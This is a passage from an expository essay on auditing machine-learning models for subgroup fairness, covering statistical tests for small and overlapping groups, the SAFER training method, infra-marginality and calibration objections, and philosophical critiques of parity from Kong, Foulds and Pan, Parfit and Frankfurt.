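Testing thousands of groups creates a second source of error. If 2,592 groups all had exactly the required accuracy, testing each with a 5% risk of a false alarm would fail about 130 of them by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, which here gives each test a risk of about 0.002%. The correction works even for overlapping groups such as "women", "Black women" and "Black women over 50", because the chance of at least one error never exceeds the sum of the separate chances, even when the errors aren't independent.

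The correction makes the optimist even more lenient. The multiplier in the formula rises from 1.645 to about 4.1, so a group of 25 would pass the 0.7 standard with only 8 correct predictions, or 32%. Each attribute an auditor adds therefore lowers the accuracy that every group already on the list needs to pass.

An auditor who presumes a model is inadequate until it passes needs no correction for multiple tests when the question is whether it passes for every group. If the model's accuracy is too low for older women, the auditor can approve it by mistake only if it passes for them. The chance of that is at most 5%, and requiring the model to pass for other groups as well cannot raise it. But good models seldom pass every test. A model with a true accuracy of 80% has about an 81% chance of passing for one group of 100 people, but only about a 12% chance of passing for ten separate groups of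 that size. If the auditor instead wants to publish a list of the groups for which the model is good enough, a correction is needed, because each group on the list is another chance to be wrong.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, treat both tasks more precisely. They use "certifying" to mean showing that a model performs adequately for a group, and "flagging" to mean identifying a group that it harms. To certify, they calculate bounds that hold for all groups at once. In large samples, the probability that at least one bound is wrong approaches the chosen level, such as 5%. To flag, they control the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of flags that are mistaken. They chose the weaker guarantee for flags because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate.

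In one application, they examined 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in 58 subgroups formed from race, gender and age. They flagged subgroups whose false positive rate appeared to be more than five percentage points above average, while limiting the expected share of mistaken flags to 10%. They argue that some disparity is almost inevitable with so many subgroups, so the useful task is to locate the severe disparities.

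Their bounds come from the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Small groups interfere with this method because their measured gaps vary so much that they dominate the calculation. Cherian and Candès first multiplied each group's error by the square of its share, which made the method valid but made the margins for small groups too wide to be useful. The margin for a group with a 5% share was 100 times as wide as for one with a 50% share, whereas ordinary sampling error would make it only about three times as wide. Rescaling the errors narrowed the margins for moderately small groups to a useful size but widened them for the largest groups. The method still treats groups below a chosen minimum share, which was 1% in one example, especially cautiously.

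In a test on 4,000 simulated cases, a model predicted a range of outcomes that should contain the true one 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès used the rescaled method to bound how often it did so in 1,275 groups at once, each group being one of many overlapping intervals of a variable. With 95% confidence, the predicted range contained the true outcome at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2. So testing a great many groups doesn't by itself make the bounds worthless, and the number of people in each group matters far more.

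Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, address a different weakness in many tests, which is that they check for a gap of exactly zero. With enough data, an auditor can detect a gap too small to matter to anyone. Tang and colleagues therefore set a tolerance in advance and ask whether the gap exceeds it. Take a sample of 1,000 of the imaginary lender's applicants that includes 50 older women. Their approval rate is 16 percentage points below the overall rate, and the simple large-sample formula puts the lowest plausible gap at about 5 points. If the tolerance is 3 points, the auditor can declare a violation. If it is 10, the auditor can say only that a gap exists. (Tang and colleagues use a more flexible method, empirical likelihood, which doesn't require a separate estimate of the standard error.)

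They also distinguish two purposes for an audit. Formal certification, by which they mean certifying a violation, keeps the risk of a false accusation at or below a fixed level in large samples. Screening accepts more false alarms near the tolerance limit to miss fewer real problems. Both start by presuming that the gap is acceptable, so screening is still a form of the optimist's approach, though a stricter one. Their guarantees also assume that no group's share of the population is close to zero.

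Tang and colleagues point out that a false accusation can harm an organisation or a regulator, while Cherian and Candès worry more about a false certificate. Statisticians can calculate how often each error will occur under a given rule, but someone still has to decide which error is worse.

### Size-adaptive testing

Large-sample formulas fail for small groups, so Ferrara and colleagues' method, size-adaptive fairness testing, uses one test for large groups and another for small ones. Its main version compares a group's approval rate with the rate for everyone else, using the counts of approvals and refusals inside and outside the group.

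If all four counts are at least 30, the method uses a Wald test, a standard large-sample test that divides the measured gap by its estimated standard error. It reports a violation if the result is too large to attribute to chance. If any count is below 30, the method uses Bayesian inference instead. It starts with a prior, a set of assumptions, made before looking at the data, about which rates are plausible. The default prior is flat, meaning that it gives equal weight to every mixture of the four outcomes. The method updates the prior with the actual counts, draws thousands of plausible sets of rates and calculates the gap in each. It reports a violation if zero lies outside the middle 95% of those gaps.

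One of the groups in their tests contained just two people, girls under 18 in the "Other" race category of the 1994 census data. The Wald method put the gap in predicted high incomes between −20.4 and −19.2 percentage points, a range far too narrow for a sample of two. The bootstrap gave the same range, because resampling two identical predictions always yields the same predictions. The Bayesian method gave a range of −19.0 to +48.8 points.

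The Bayesian range represents the uncertainty much better, but it depends heavily on the prior. It lies mostly above zero and doesn't contain the measured gap of about −20 points. With only two people, the flat prior contributes about as much as the data, and it pulls the girls' predicted rate up towards 50%, even though the rate for everyone else is about 20%. When Ferrara and colleagues based the prior on the training data instead, the ranges shifted to mostly negative values, such as −24.0 to +1.4 points. All the Bayesian ranges they reported for this group included zero, though with the strongest prior the upper end was 0.000. For a group of 1,522 Black people in the same data, all the methods roughly agreed.

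Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a common rule that reports a violation whenever a gap exceeds 10 percentage points. They split the census and COMPAS data at random 20 times, each time training a model on two thirds of the people and auditing it on the rest. The fixed rule flagged small groups whose gaps could easily have been chance, and missed smaller but statistically clear gaps in large groups. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed rule reported a violation in roughly half of the splits, while their test reported none.

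They also found that no single threshold for Kearns and colleagues' weighted gap could separate the groups that their own test flagged as violations from the rest. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it assumes their test is correct. There was little reason to expect agreement, since the test checks whether a gap is distinguishable from zero, while the weighted gap accounts for how many people the gap affects.

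The choice of method changed relatively few results. Across all the subgroups and splits of the census data, the researchers found 1,097 violations with the switch at 30. When they lowered it to 1, so that the Wald test handled almost every group, they found 1,159, about 6% more. The number was nearly constant for any switch above about 10. The correction matters a lot for a group of two people, but most of the violations in these data were in groups large enough for either method.

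Some groups are too small for any result to count as a violation. Ferrara and colleagues call this the "no-power" zone and calculate where it ends. If a model refuses half of the population, a group of 10 needs at least 9 refusals before the test detects a disadvantage. If the model refuses 90% of the population, the group needs at least 35 members, and in a group of exactly 35 all of them must be refused. Many selective decisions, such as hiring for a popular job, have similarly high refusal rates. A group of 30 applicants could all be turned away without the test detecting a violation, because 30 refusals could too easily happen by chance.

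Ferrara and colleagues' algorithm tests each subgroup separately and does not correct for the number of tests. An auditor who ran it on hundreds of subgroups would need to add that correction, which would make violations against smaller groups even harder to detect.

### Penalising only the gaps that exceed sampling noise

Sampling noise can also mislead a developer who is trying to make a model fairer. Many training methods add a penalty for every measured gap between groups. If a group has only five people in the training data, its gap may be mostly due to chance, and the model can become less accurate by correcting a disparity that doesn't exist. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this fairness overfitting and proposes a metric and a training method, SAFER, that respond only to gaps larger than chance would explain.

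The metric, called the significant excess, is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval for a group's gap, or zero if the interval includes zero. In a sample of 1,000 of the imaginary lender's applicants, older women's approval rate is 16.8 percentage points below everyone else's. The simple formula gives a 95% interval from −29.9 to −3.7 points, so the significant excess is 3.7 points. Averaging the significant excess over all subgroups gives a score for the whole model.

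SAFER adds a training penalty that grows with the part of each gap above a significance threshold. It measures the evidence for a gap with a likelihood-ratio statistic, which compares how well two separate rates and one shared rate fit the data. A Wald statistic is simpler but has the same flaw as the pessimist's bound for one person. When a tiny group's predictions are all the same, the group's estimated standard error falls towards zero and the statistic becomes very large. In a test on the census data, such groups made up 2.7% of the total but accounted for 99% of the penalty in a method that used the Wald statistic. A model could also lower a Wald penalty by increasing the estimated error instead of reducing the gap.

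The main experiments used equal opportunity, which compares groups' true positive rates. Only people whose true outcome was positive count, so the samples are even smaller. For each method, the researchers looked for the most accurate model whose average significant excess was at most half that of an ordinary model. The table gives that model's log loss, a measure of prediction error that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower is better, and a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would score 0.693.

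| Dataset | Average positive cases per subgroup in training | SAFER | Penalty on every gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 4.9 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| German credit | 10.9 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwanese credit | 11.6 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| COMPAS | 35.5 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| US public health coverage | 103.5 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER had the lowest loss on all five datasets, and its advantage was largest on the census data, where the subgroups were smallest. In a smaller set of runs on the census data, one SAFER model had an average significant excess of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for the ordinary model. But it made worse predictions, with a log loss of 0.387 compared with 0.334.

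The comparison favours SAFER in two ways. It measures fairness by significant excess, which SAFER was designed to reduce. SAFER also uses a close approximation of the model's final yes-or-no decisions, while the ordinary penalty uses raw probabilities, so the two methods differ in more than their treatment of noise. When the researchers removed that approximation, log loss on the census data rose by about 0.14 at a similar level of fairness. Removing the significance threshold had no effect on COMPAS, and on the census data it did harm only when the fairness penalty was strong. Much of SAFER's advantage on the census data may therefore have little to do with ignoring noise.

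The German credit data give the clearest evidence for the threshold. An ordinary model trained on 500 people showed an average of only 0.3 statistically significant gaps among about 31 subgroups. SAFER left the model's log loss at about 0.53 over a wide range of penalty strengths. Without the threshold, the model was also penalized for gaps that might not have been real, and its log loss rose to about 0.69, no better than giving everyone a 50% chance.

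### Whether ignoring uncertain gaps lowers the standard

With only 500 test cases divided among 31 overlapping subgroups, the German data could easily hide a serious disparity, so the absence of significant gaps doesn't show that the model was fair. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* illustrates this problem with generated data in which the true gap was known to be 15 points. People with a positive outcome were correctly identified 85% of the time in a large reference group and 70% of the time in some smaller groups. The researchers varied how many positive cases each small group contained.

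| Positive cases in the group | How often the test certified the 15-point gap |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 9% |
| 30 | about 52% |
| 120 | about 95% |

In a related experiment, the test certified a gap in about 11% of small groups that averaged six positive cases and had a true 15-point gap. It also certified a gap in about 7% of groups that had none, so it could barely distinguish unfair treatment from fair treatment in the smallest groups.

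An auditor who uses significant excess as a verdict therefore repeats the optimist's mistake. For the imaginary lender, the measured gap of 16.8 points between older women and everyone else gives an excess of zero in a sample of 200 applicants, 3.7 points in a sample of 1,000 and 12.7 points in a sample of 10,000, although the lender treats older women identically in all three cases. Under this metric, a small group has to suffer a larger gap than a big one before the gap counts, which violates Minimal Justice. A developer can also improve the score by collecting less data, which violates Incentive Compatibility. Size-adaptive testing has the same problem if the auditor reads "no violation detected" as "fair".

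Ignoring uncertain gaps is easier to defend as a rule for training a model. In the artificial data, the small groups with about six positive cases had an average measured gap of 20.0 points on new data under an ordinary model. A penalty on every gap reduced this by 3.7 points, while SAFER reduced it by 7.1 points at a similar log loss. On the training data, the two reductions were much closer, at 9.0 and 9.8 points. The model trained with the ordinary penalty had apparently fitted the quirks of the few people in its training sample, so much of the improvement disappeared on new data. This is one comparison on artificial data, over ten runs, but it suggests that penalizing every measured gap may not help the people the penalty is meant to protect.

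*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends that auditors label a group without a certified gap "unresolved" and report its measured gap, confidence interval and size, along with how large a gap the test could have detected. Unlike a simple pass or fail, this separates cases where the data show that the model meets the standard for a group, cases where they show that it falls short, and cases where they show neither. An auditor can identify all three by using the optimist's and pessimist's bounds together, with a better formula for small samples. In the earlier example with a required accuracy of 0.7, both groups of 25 would be unresolved, the group of 1,000 with 60% accuracy would fail, and the group of 1,000 with 80% accuracy would pass.

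Some cases will stay unresolved however long the auditor waits. Pooling small groups into larger ones gives more precise estimates, but it can reintroduce fairness gerrymandering. Where harm seems likely but can't be confirmed statistically, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests using other kinds of evidence, such as how the decision procedure works, which features the model uses and what the organisation has done.

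Someone must decide whether to use the model on the unresolved groups in the meantime. If it can be used until someone proves harm, the people in those groups bear the risk. Requiring proof of fairness first shifts the risk to the developer, or to anyone who would have benefited from the model. The court in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* took the first approach. Its caution about small numbers was statistically reasonable, but it helped leave the plaintiff with almost no way to prove her case.

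## The objection that equal rates are the wrong target

Some critics would reject subgroup parity even if an auditor could measure every group exactly. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel think parity often requires too much, because when groups differ in risk, a lender can equalise its rates only by treating similar applicants differently. Kong thinks equal rates may not be enough, because they can leave an existing imbalance in place.

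### One threshold and unequal error rates

Suppose a lender knows every applicant's exact risk of default. It earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default. At a risk of 0.1 it makes $200 per loan on average, and at 0.4 it loses $100. It breaks even at 0.3, so it refuses anyone at or above that level, whatever their group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants at risk 0.1, all approved | 50 | 80 |
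| Applicants at risk 0.4, all refused | 50 | 20 |
| Refusal rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who would repay | 45 + 30 = 75 | 72 + 12 = 84 |
| Refusals among those who would repay | 30/75 = 40% | 12/84 = 14% |

A creditworthy person in group A is almost three times as likely to be refused, even though the lender applies one rule, estimates risk exactly, and gives people with the same risk the same answer. The gap arises because more of group A's members have a 0.4 risk of default, and 60% of people at that risk would repay.

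Comparing error rates between groups runs into the problem of infra-marginality, a term from research on discrimination by the police. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains the problem by contrasting the margin with the average. The margin is the decision threshold, which a prejudiced lender would make stricter for one group. An error rate is an average that includes people far from the threshold, so it depends on how risk is spread within the group as well as on the decision rule.

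Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example in which a group's false positive rate is misleading. Suppose prosecutors start charging many more Black people with minor drug offences. The new defendants pose little risk of violence, so judges release them before trial. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls because the group now includes more released people who would not reoffend. But judges are detaining the same people as before, and the new policy has arguably harmed the Black community.

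Corbett-Davies and Goel would usually prefer a threshold rule. The decision maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible, using race or gender if that helps, and applies one threshold to everyone. If each type of error does equal harm no matter whom it affects, this rule produces the greatest total benefit. In Florida data, for example, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a judge who ignored gender would hold women to a stricter standard.

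The imaginary lender could equalise its error rates by approving about 32 of group A's 50 high-risk applicants while still refusing all 20 of group B's. It would lose about $3,200, and about 13 of the 32 new borrowers would default and face fees and damaged credit. It would help nobody if the lender instead equalised the rates by refusing 24 low-risk members of group B.

Corbett-Davies and Goel considered judges in Broward County, Florida, and assumed that the right policy would be to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. They estimated that the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to raise the threshold to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for white ones. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation.) Judges would then detain white defendants whose risk didn't justify it and release some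 high-risk Black defendants. Much of the harm from those releases could fall on Black communities.

A developer could also reach parity by making the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores of Black defendants less precise by averaging the scores of high-risk and low-risk people together. The original scores ranked a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time. The false positive rates became equal only when that figure had fallen to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

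The later journal version, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), adds a medical example that shows the harms of parity more clearly. In a sample of about 15,000 American adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. If doctors screened everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To test 75% of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans would have one they didn't need. Nobody would benefit from the change, because testing one patient doesn't prevent another from being tested.

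### Why more subgroups produce more gaps

Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect almost any two groups that weren't formed at random to differ in risk, because groups differ in so many social and economic ways. They prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best threshold rule gives neither equal selection rates nor equal false positive rates. Even if two groups' rates happened to be equal, a slight change in either group's risk distribution would usually make them unequal.

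The theorem concerns exact equality, and most auditors allow some tolerance. But gaps tend to grow as an auditor adds attributes, for example by splitting the lender's two groups by age.

| Subgroup | At risk 0.1 | At risk 0.4 | Refusals among those who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, younger | 15 | 35 | 61% |
| A, older | 35 | 15 | 22% |
| B, younger | 35 | 15 | 22% |
| B, older | 45 | 5 | 7% |

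The lender hasn't changed any decisions, but the largest ratio between groups has risen from 2.8 to 8.8. Splitting groups can never narrow the range. It also adds comparisons: two groups make one pair, four make six, and 1,024 make 523,776. More data would not remove these gaps, because they don't come from sampling error.

This weakens one advantage of subgroup metrics, that outsiders can compute them without knowing how a model works. An outsider who found rates of 61% and 7% could not tell whether the lender was holding younger members of group A to a stricter standard. To find out, they would need good risk estimates or a way to infer the threshold.

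The objection is weaker when nobody is deciding how much risk to accept. Labeling a photographed face doesn't involve a risk that a company could reasonably decline to take, and a system that mislabels darker-skinned women works badly for them. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves treat the Gender Shades results as a fault, possibly caused by too few darker faces in the training data.

### Calibration and label bias

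The lender's risk estimates are perfectly calibrated, but Corbett-Davies and Goel consider calibration a desirable but weak test of fairness, because a lender can discriminate with calibrated scores. Suppose a third group lives in one neighbourhood and has 20 people at risk 0.1 and 80 at risk 0.4. A lender that looks only at the neighbourhood gives everyone the average risk of 0.34 and refuses them all, including the 20 who are low-risk. The score is still calibrated, since 34% of the people who receive it would default. American banks once used a similar practice, redlining, to deny loans to Black applicants. A careless developer could have the same effect by leaving out income and credit history.

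Multicalibration would reveal the problem only if the auditor's list included a subgroup whose true risk differed from its score, such as high earners in that neighbourhood. An auditor who listed only subgroups defined by race, gender and age might miss it.

Calibration also depends on the outcome the developer recorded. Corbett-Davies and Goel use "label bias" for errors in that outcome, and call it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. For example, suppose 20% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a minor drug offence, but the police catch half the offenders in one and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are then 10% and 5%. A model could predict arrests perfectly and still rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, though they offend no more often.

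No fairness metric can detect this from the arrest records alone. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting outcomes that are recorded with less bias, such as arrests for violent crime, whose racial pattern roughly matches victims' reports. They are more confident about lending, where a missed payment is the event the lender wants to predict. But a lender normally sees repayment only from the people it approved.

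Human judgements can be worse labels than arrests. *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (Foulds and Pan, 2020) describes a program that St George's, a British medical school, developed around 1980 to screen applicants. Its designers adjusted it until its scores correlated more than 90% with the selection panel's. Although the program was very accurate by that standard, it reduced the chances of an interview for women and racial minorities because it copied the panel.

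### When equal rates require too little

Equal selection rates do not restrict whom an institution selects within each group. In the blog post *approaching fairness* (2016), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt imagined a luxury hotel chain that advertises a promotion to wealthy white people, who are likely to visit, and to less affluent Black people, who are not. If the same share of white people and Black people see the advertisement, the campaign satisfies parity. Something similar can happen by accident when a developer has little data on one group and the model selects people from that group almost at random.

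Kong objects to parity even when the selection within each group is sensible. In Kong's example, 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy. Admitting a third of each group achieves parity, but the new class of 10 white men and 1 Black woman has the same racial and gender imbalance as the applicants.

Kong's complaint includes the makeup of the applicant pool. Black people made up 1.1% of philosophy PhDs in a 2018 survey, compared with 8.8% of all doctorates, and a 2016 estimate found that only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy PhD in the United States. Black women studying philosophy therefore find few Black women to mentor them, and departments may not take their interests seriously. Some drop out and others never apply. Kong argues that a fair programme might need to admit at least two of the three Black women applicants to counteract these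 barriers.

Subgroup metrics would count this remedy as unfair. If the programme had 11 places and gave two to Black women, it would admit 67% of them and 30% of the white men. The worst-case ratio would fall from 1 to 0.45, far below the four-fifths threshold. The metric depends only on the size of the gap, so it does not distinguish an attempt to correct an exclusion from the exclusion.

Kong's example leaves out the applicants' qualifications, which a supporter of threshold rules would want to know first. If the three women were the strongest applicants, a single threshold would admit them all. If the barriers Kong describes had weakened their records, the programme would have to decide whether to make allowance for that.

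### Equality, priority and sufficiency

The question of what matters when some people have less than others underlies these disputes, and philosophers have debated it for decades. Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991) distinguishes caring about the gap between people from caring about those who are badly off.

Parfit's levelling-down objection applies to anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself. If the better off lose something and nobody gains, inequality falls, so on this view the change is an improvement in at least one respect, which many people find hard to believe. Foulds and Pan retell a satirical version in which an algorithm chooses which old people to turn into food and mostly picks white men. Its designers restore parity by having it pick more women and transgender people. The levelling-down objection doesn't affect egalitarians who oppose inequality only when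 it results from injustice, a position Parfit also described.

On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, so a gap between the better off and the worse off has no importance of its own. Helping the worse off will often narrow the gap, but a supporter of this view sees no value in narrowing it by harming the better off.

Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) defended sufficiency, the view that the important thing is for everyone to have enough, and that inequality above that level doesn't matter morally. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, and there are only forty units. If they share equally, each gets four units and everyone dies, but giving five units each to eight of them could save those eight.

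Parfit and Frankfurt were writing about people's lives and resources, so applying their views to a model takes some interpretation. Suppose a lender can choose among three models for two groups of equal size. The first two columns of figures show the share of creditworthy people in each group whom each model approves. To apply the priority view, the lender counts every percentage point below 85 twice. To apply the sufficiency view, it requires a share of at least 75% in each group.

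| Model | Group C | Group D | Equality: gap | Priority: weighted total | Sufficiency: 75% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 78% | 20 points | 339 | Pass |
| 2 | 76% | 76% | 0 points | 304 | Pass |
| 3 | 88% | 86% | 2 points | 344 | Pass |

A lender that cared only about equality would choose model 2, although it serves both groups worse than either alternative. Under priority, the lender would choose model 3, even though model 1 has a slightly higher unweighted total. Under sufficiency, the lender has no fairness reason to prefer any of them. The ranking depends on the weights or floor someone chooses. With a floor of 80%, for example, only model 3 would pass.

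Subgroup parity is an equality metric. The optimist's and pessimist's metrics of Himmelreich and colleagues are sufficiency metrics, since they compare each group's accuracy with a required level. A priority metric would need some measure of how badly off people are, which error rates don't provide. For instance, a refusal might harm a poor applicant much more than a rich one, even if the lender refuses both groups equally often.

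Priority can also justify departing from a single threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that policymakers might set a higher risk threshold for detaining a single parent, because detention would do more harm. Kong's argument for admitting more Black women is partly compatible with priority, but it draws instead on Iris Marion Young's criticism of theories that reduce justice to distribution. Kong wants the programme to counteract oppression.

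### Whether differences in risk justify unequal rates

Foulds and Pan defend equal outcomes, rather than equal error rates, against the objection from infra-marginality. Their argument therefore applies to the imaginary lender's refusal rates of 50% and 20%. They think the objection assumes that a person's risk shows what decision the person deserves, and that groups differ in risk for legitimate reasons.

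Even a perfectly measured risk can result from injustice. If the police and courts unfairly imprison more people from one group, and prison makes people more likely to offend, then members of that group really will have a higher risk. Removing label bias would not remove this difference, because the labels would be correct. Foulds and Pan borrow an analogy from a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson, in which two runners race, one with shackled legs. When the judges stop the race, the free runner has covered fifty yards and the shackled runner ten, so removing the shackles still leaves a gap of forty yards.

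Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination has contributed to differences in reoffending. But they think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for estimating those differences accurately, and they doubt that changing the scores would lead to better policy. In their view, statisticians should estimate risk, and policymakers should decide separately what to do about it. Foulds and Pan also separate prediction from decision, and they use the distinction to argue that a college may fairly depart from an accurate prediction of grades when choosing whom to admit.

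Much then depends on whether the decision benefits the person who receives it. A place at university can help a student make up for earlier disadvantages, so there is a case for offering it despite a lower predicted grade, whereas an unnecessary blood test does not compensate anyone for injustice. A loan is somewhere in between, because it could help a family escape poverty, but a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than before.

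When nobody knows why groups differ, Foulds and Pan would often put the burden of proof on those who want to keep the disparity. A company that removes a legitimate disparity harms an advantaged group, which usually has more resources to bear the harm than the disadvantaged group that suffers if an unjust disparity remains. Foulds and Pan conclude that parity has the lower expected harm if the disparity is at least as likely to be unjust as not.

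This argument works best when parity transfers a benefit from one group to another. It doesn't work for diabetes screening, where equal rates would harm members of both groups, and it's doubtful for loans that borrowers can't repay. Foulds and Pan advise against parity where groups differ for legitimate reasons, and prefer equal error rates where the harm comes from mistaken predictions. They also suggest limiting the loss of accuracy, for example by keeping at least 95% of a model's original accuracy.

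The objection from infra-marginality does not obviously apply when no outcome is better than another for everyone. Foulds and Pan describe a career adviser, trained on social media data, that disproportionately recommended computer science and management to boys and nursing and homemaking to girls. The system was repeating a stereotype, not applying a risk threshold, and training it for parity reduced the problem.

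### Attempts to combine the two concerns

One way to combine the concerns is to measure how much parity disadvantages individuals. In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) calculate the share of decisions that differ from those of a single threshold on true risk. They warn that a model trained for parity between races may disadvantage women of the advantaged race, and that checking race alone would not reveal this. In their experiments, stronger group fairness constraints generally made more decisions differ from the single-threshold rule.

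The measure can give levelling down a better score, even though it helps no applicant. If the imaginary lender reached parity by approving 32 high-risk members of group A, 16% of its 200 decisions would differ from the threshold rule, compared with only 12% if it refused 24 low-risk members of group B instead. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that the measure requires true risks, which are rarely available. They think it suits settings such as weapons searches, where officials can record an objective outcome for a representative sample of people.

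Rahman and colleagues' eight metrics reflect both positions. The infra-marginal metrics compare only similarly qualified people, while the intersectional ones are based on the view that group disparities are signs of systemic disadvantage. For the imaginary lender, the ratio of group A's approval rate to group B's is 50/80, or about 0.63, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the ratio is 1 among people with the same risk.

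Rahman and colleagues match people on merit, which they estimate from a few features they regard as relatively fair. They were partly inspired by criticism of the Apple Card, a credit card. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported that his credit limit was ten times his wife's, although their finances were similar. In that case the fair features might be assets and credit scores. But someone who thinks credit scores carry the effects of past discrimination would not accept the match, so the original disagreement becomes one about which features are fair.

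The later paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues goes further towards a compromise than the 2018 version. It uses the example of a college that wants a class that is both well prepared and diverse. In a simulation with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them, for any policy that met one of several causal definitions of fairness, the college could find another that admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and also produced a better-prepared class.

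The efficient policies used a separate threshold for each group. The college can find such a policy by adding a bonus to the scores of disadvantaged applicants. If it normally requires a 70% predicted chance of graduating, a bonus of ten percentage points lowers the requirement for that group to 60%. The size of the bonus makes the trade-off explicit, and the admissions committee can debate it. A policy that equalizes admission rates is sometimes efficient too, but the committee has no particular reason to prefer it.

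Kong's proposal to admit two or three of the Black women could also be an efficient policy in this framework, if the committee gave enough weight to representation. Both critiques therefore allow unequal rates that favour a disadvantaged group, but Kong thinks justice calls for the higher rate, while Corbett-Davies and colleagues let the committee decide how much to value it. In 2023, the Supreme Court limited American colleges' freedom to adopt such a policy by barring them from explicitly considering race in admissions, although they may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives.

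## The objection that subgroup metrics miss structural oppression

Kong argues for admitting more Black women because they face barriers such as a lack of mentors and dismissive departments, which admission rates don't measure. She thinks subgroup parity leaves out such barriers by design. In her view, it combines the wrong things, has no principled way to choose its subgroups, and reduces justice to an even distribution.

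### Combining attributes and combining oppressions

Kong argues that people are disadvantaged by racism and sexism, not by being Black or being a woman in itself. The Combahee River Collective called these forms of oppression interlocking. An auditor who crosses race with gender gets a finer list of groups but doesn't learn why institutions treat some of them badly. Kong criticizes Foulds and Pan for suggesting that researchers can reduce intersectional bias by "simply defining more fine-grained protected groups".

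*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018), by the group that proposed differential fairness, begins with the idea that overlapping systems of oppression harm people, and infers that developers should enforce fairness at the intersections of protected attributes. Kong objects to this inference because she thinks it shifts the topic from systems of oppression to combinations of attributes.

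Kong's main example is the failure of face analysis on darker-skinned women. An engineer might blame the shortage of Black women's faces in the training data, and Kong asks what caused that shortage. Companies often collect images through crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for low pay. A worker asked for human faces may choose mostly white and male ones without noticing, because their society treats white men as the standard person. Workers also have little power over the task. Kong cites interviews in Argentina and Venezuela in which researchers found that crowdworkers risk a ban from the platform if they don't follow instructions.

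The images then go to a development team with few Black women. The company probably has no job for someone with a degree in African American studies, who might have noticed what was missing. The team trains its model on the skewed data, and the model fails on Black women.

Kong calls this oppression structural, a term she takes from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, because nobody has to intend harm for it to occur. The disadvantage comes from the ordinary working of norms, institutions and markets. A developer who adds more photographs of Black women may fix one model, but the same hiring practices and labour market will shape the next dataset.

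Kong offers this as a plausible explanation, not as a documented history of the three products in Gender Shades. Her inquiry also depends on subgroup error rates, because she is explaining a gap that Buolamwini and Gebru measured. She wants researchers to keep using categories but to study them in relation to power. So the objection is strongest against people who compute the metric and stop there.

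Foulds and colleagues do list correcting the effects of structural oppression among their five requirements, but they use oppression only as a reason for choosing parity. The imaginary lender's ε would be 0.51 whether the gap came from a prejudiced loan officer, low wages or a badly designed application form, and each of those causes needs a different remedy.

Finer categories don't guarantee an intersectional analysis. Gasdaglis and Madva, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, imagine a researcher who divides whiteness into American, Australian and European kinds, then divides the European kind into Scandinavian, German and so on. The researcher could continue for a whole career without asking whether whiteness benefits men and women differently.

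### The dilemma over where to stop

Kong next imagines a company that trains a hiring algorithm on 25 years of applications. The company counts employees as successful if they stayed at least four years and got at least one promotion. Most of its successful employees have been white men. It rarely promoted Asian women, so many of them left, and the algorithm now ranks Asian women low.

Subgroup parity would require the company to equalise hiring rates across combinations of race and gender. But Kong then describes two groups of Asian men. The first group hold work visas and went to East Coast universities, and most succeeded at the company. The second are US citizens who went to West Coast universities, and few succeeded. The algorithm will favour the first group for the same reason it favours white men. Kong asks whether the second group also needs protection, or whether its poor record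 is a coincidence.

If the company protects every possible group, it has to keep dividing applicants into smaller groups. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion subgroups, most of them empty or containing one person. Parity would then mean that every applicant has the same chance of being hired. The company could achieve that with a lottery, which has nothing in particular to do with racism or sexism.

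If the company stops subdividing groups earlier, it needs a reason to stop there. Kearns and colleagues limit their metric to groups that are large enough and simple enough to audit. Kong's essay for the Blog of the APA, *(Un)Fairness in AI*, gives an example of a similar rule, under which the company checks race and gender but ignores disability if only race and gender make a statistically meaningful difference to hiring. She objects that oppression can itself make a group too small to show such a difference. She calls the result another form of fairness gerrymandering, stretching the term to cover any arbitrary choice of groups.

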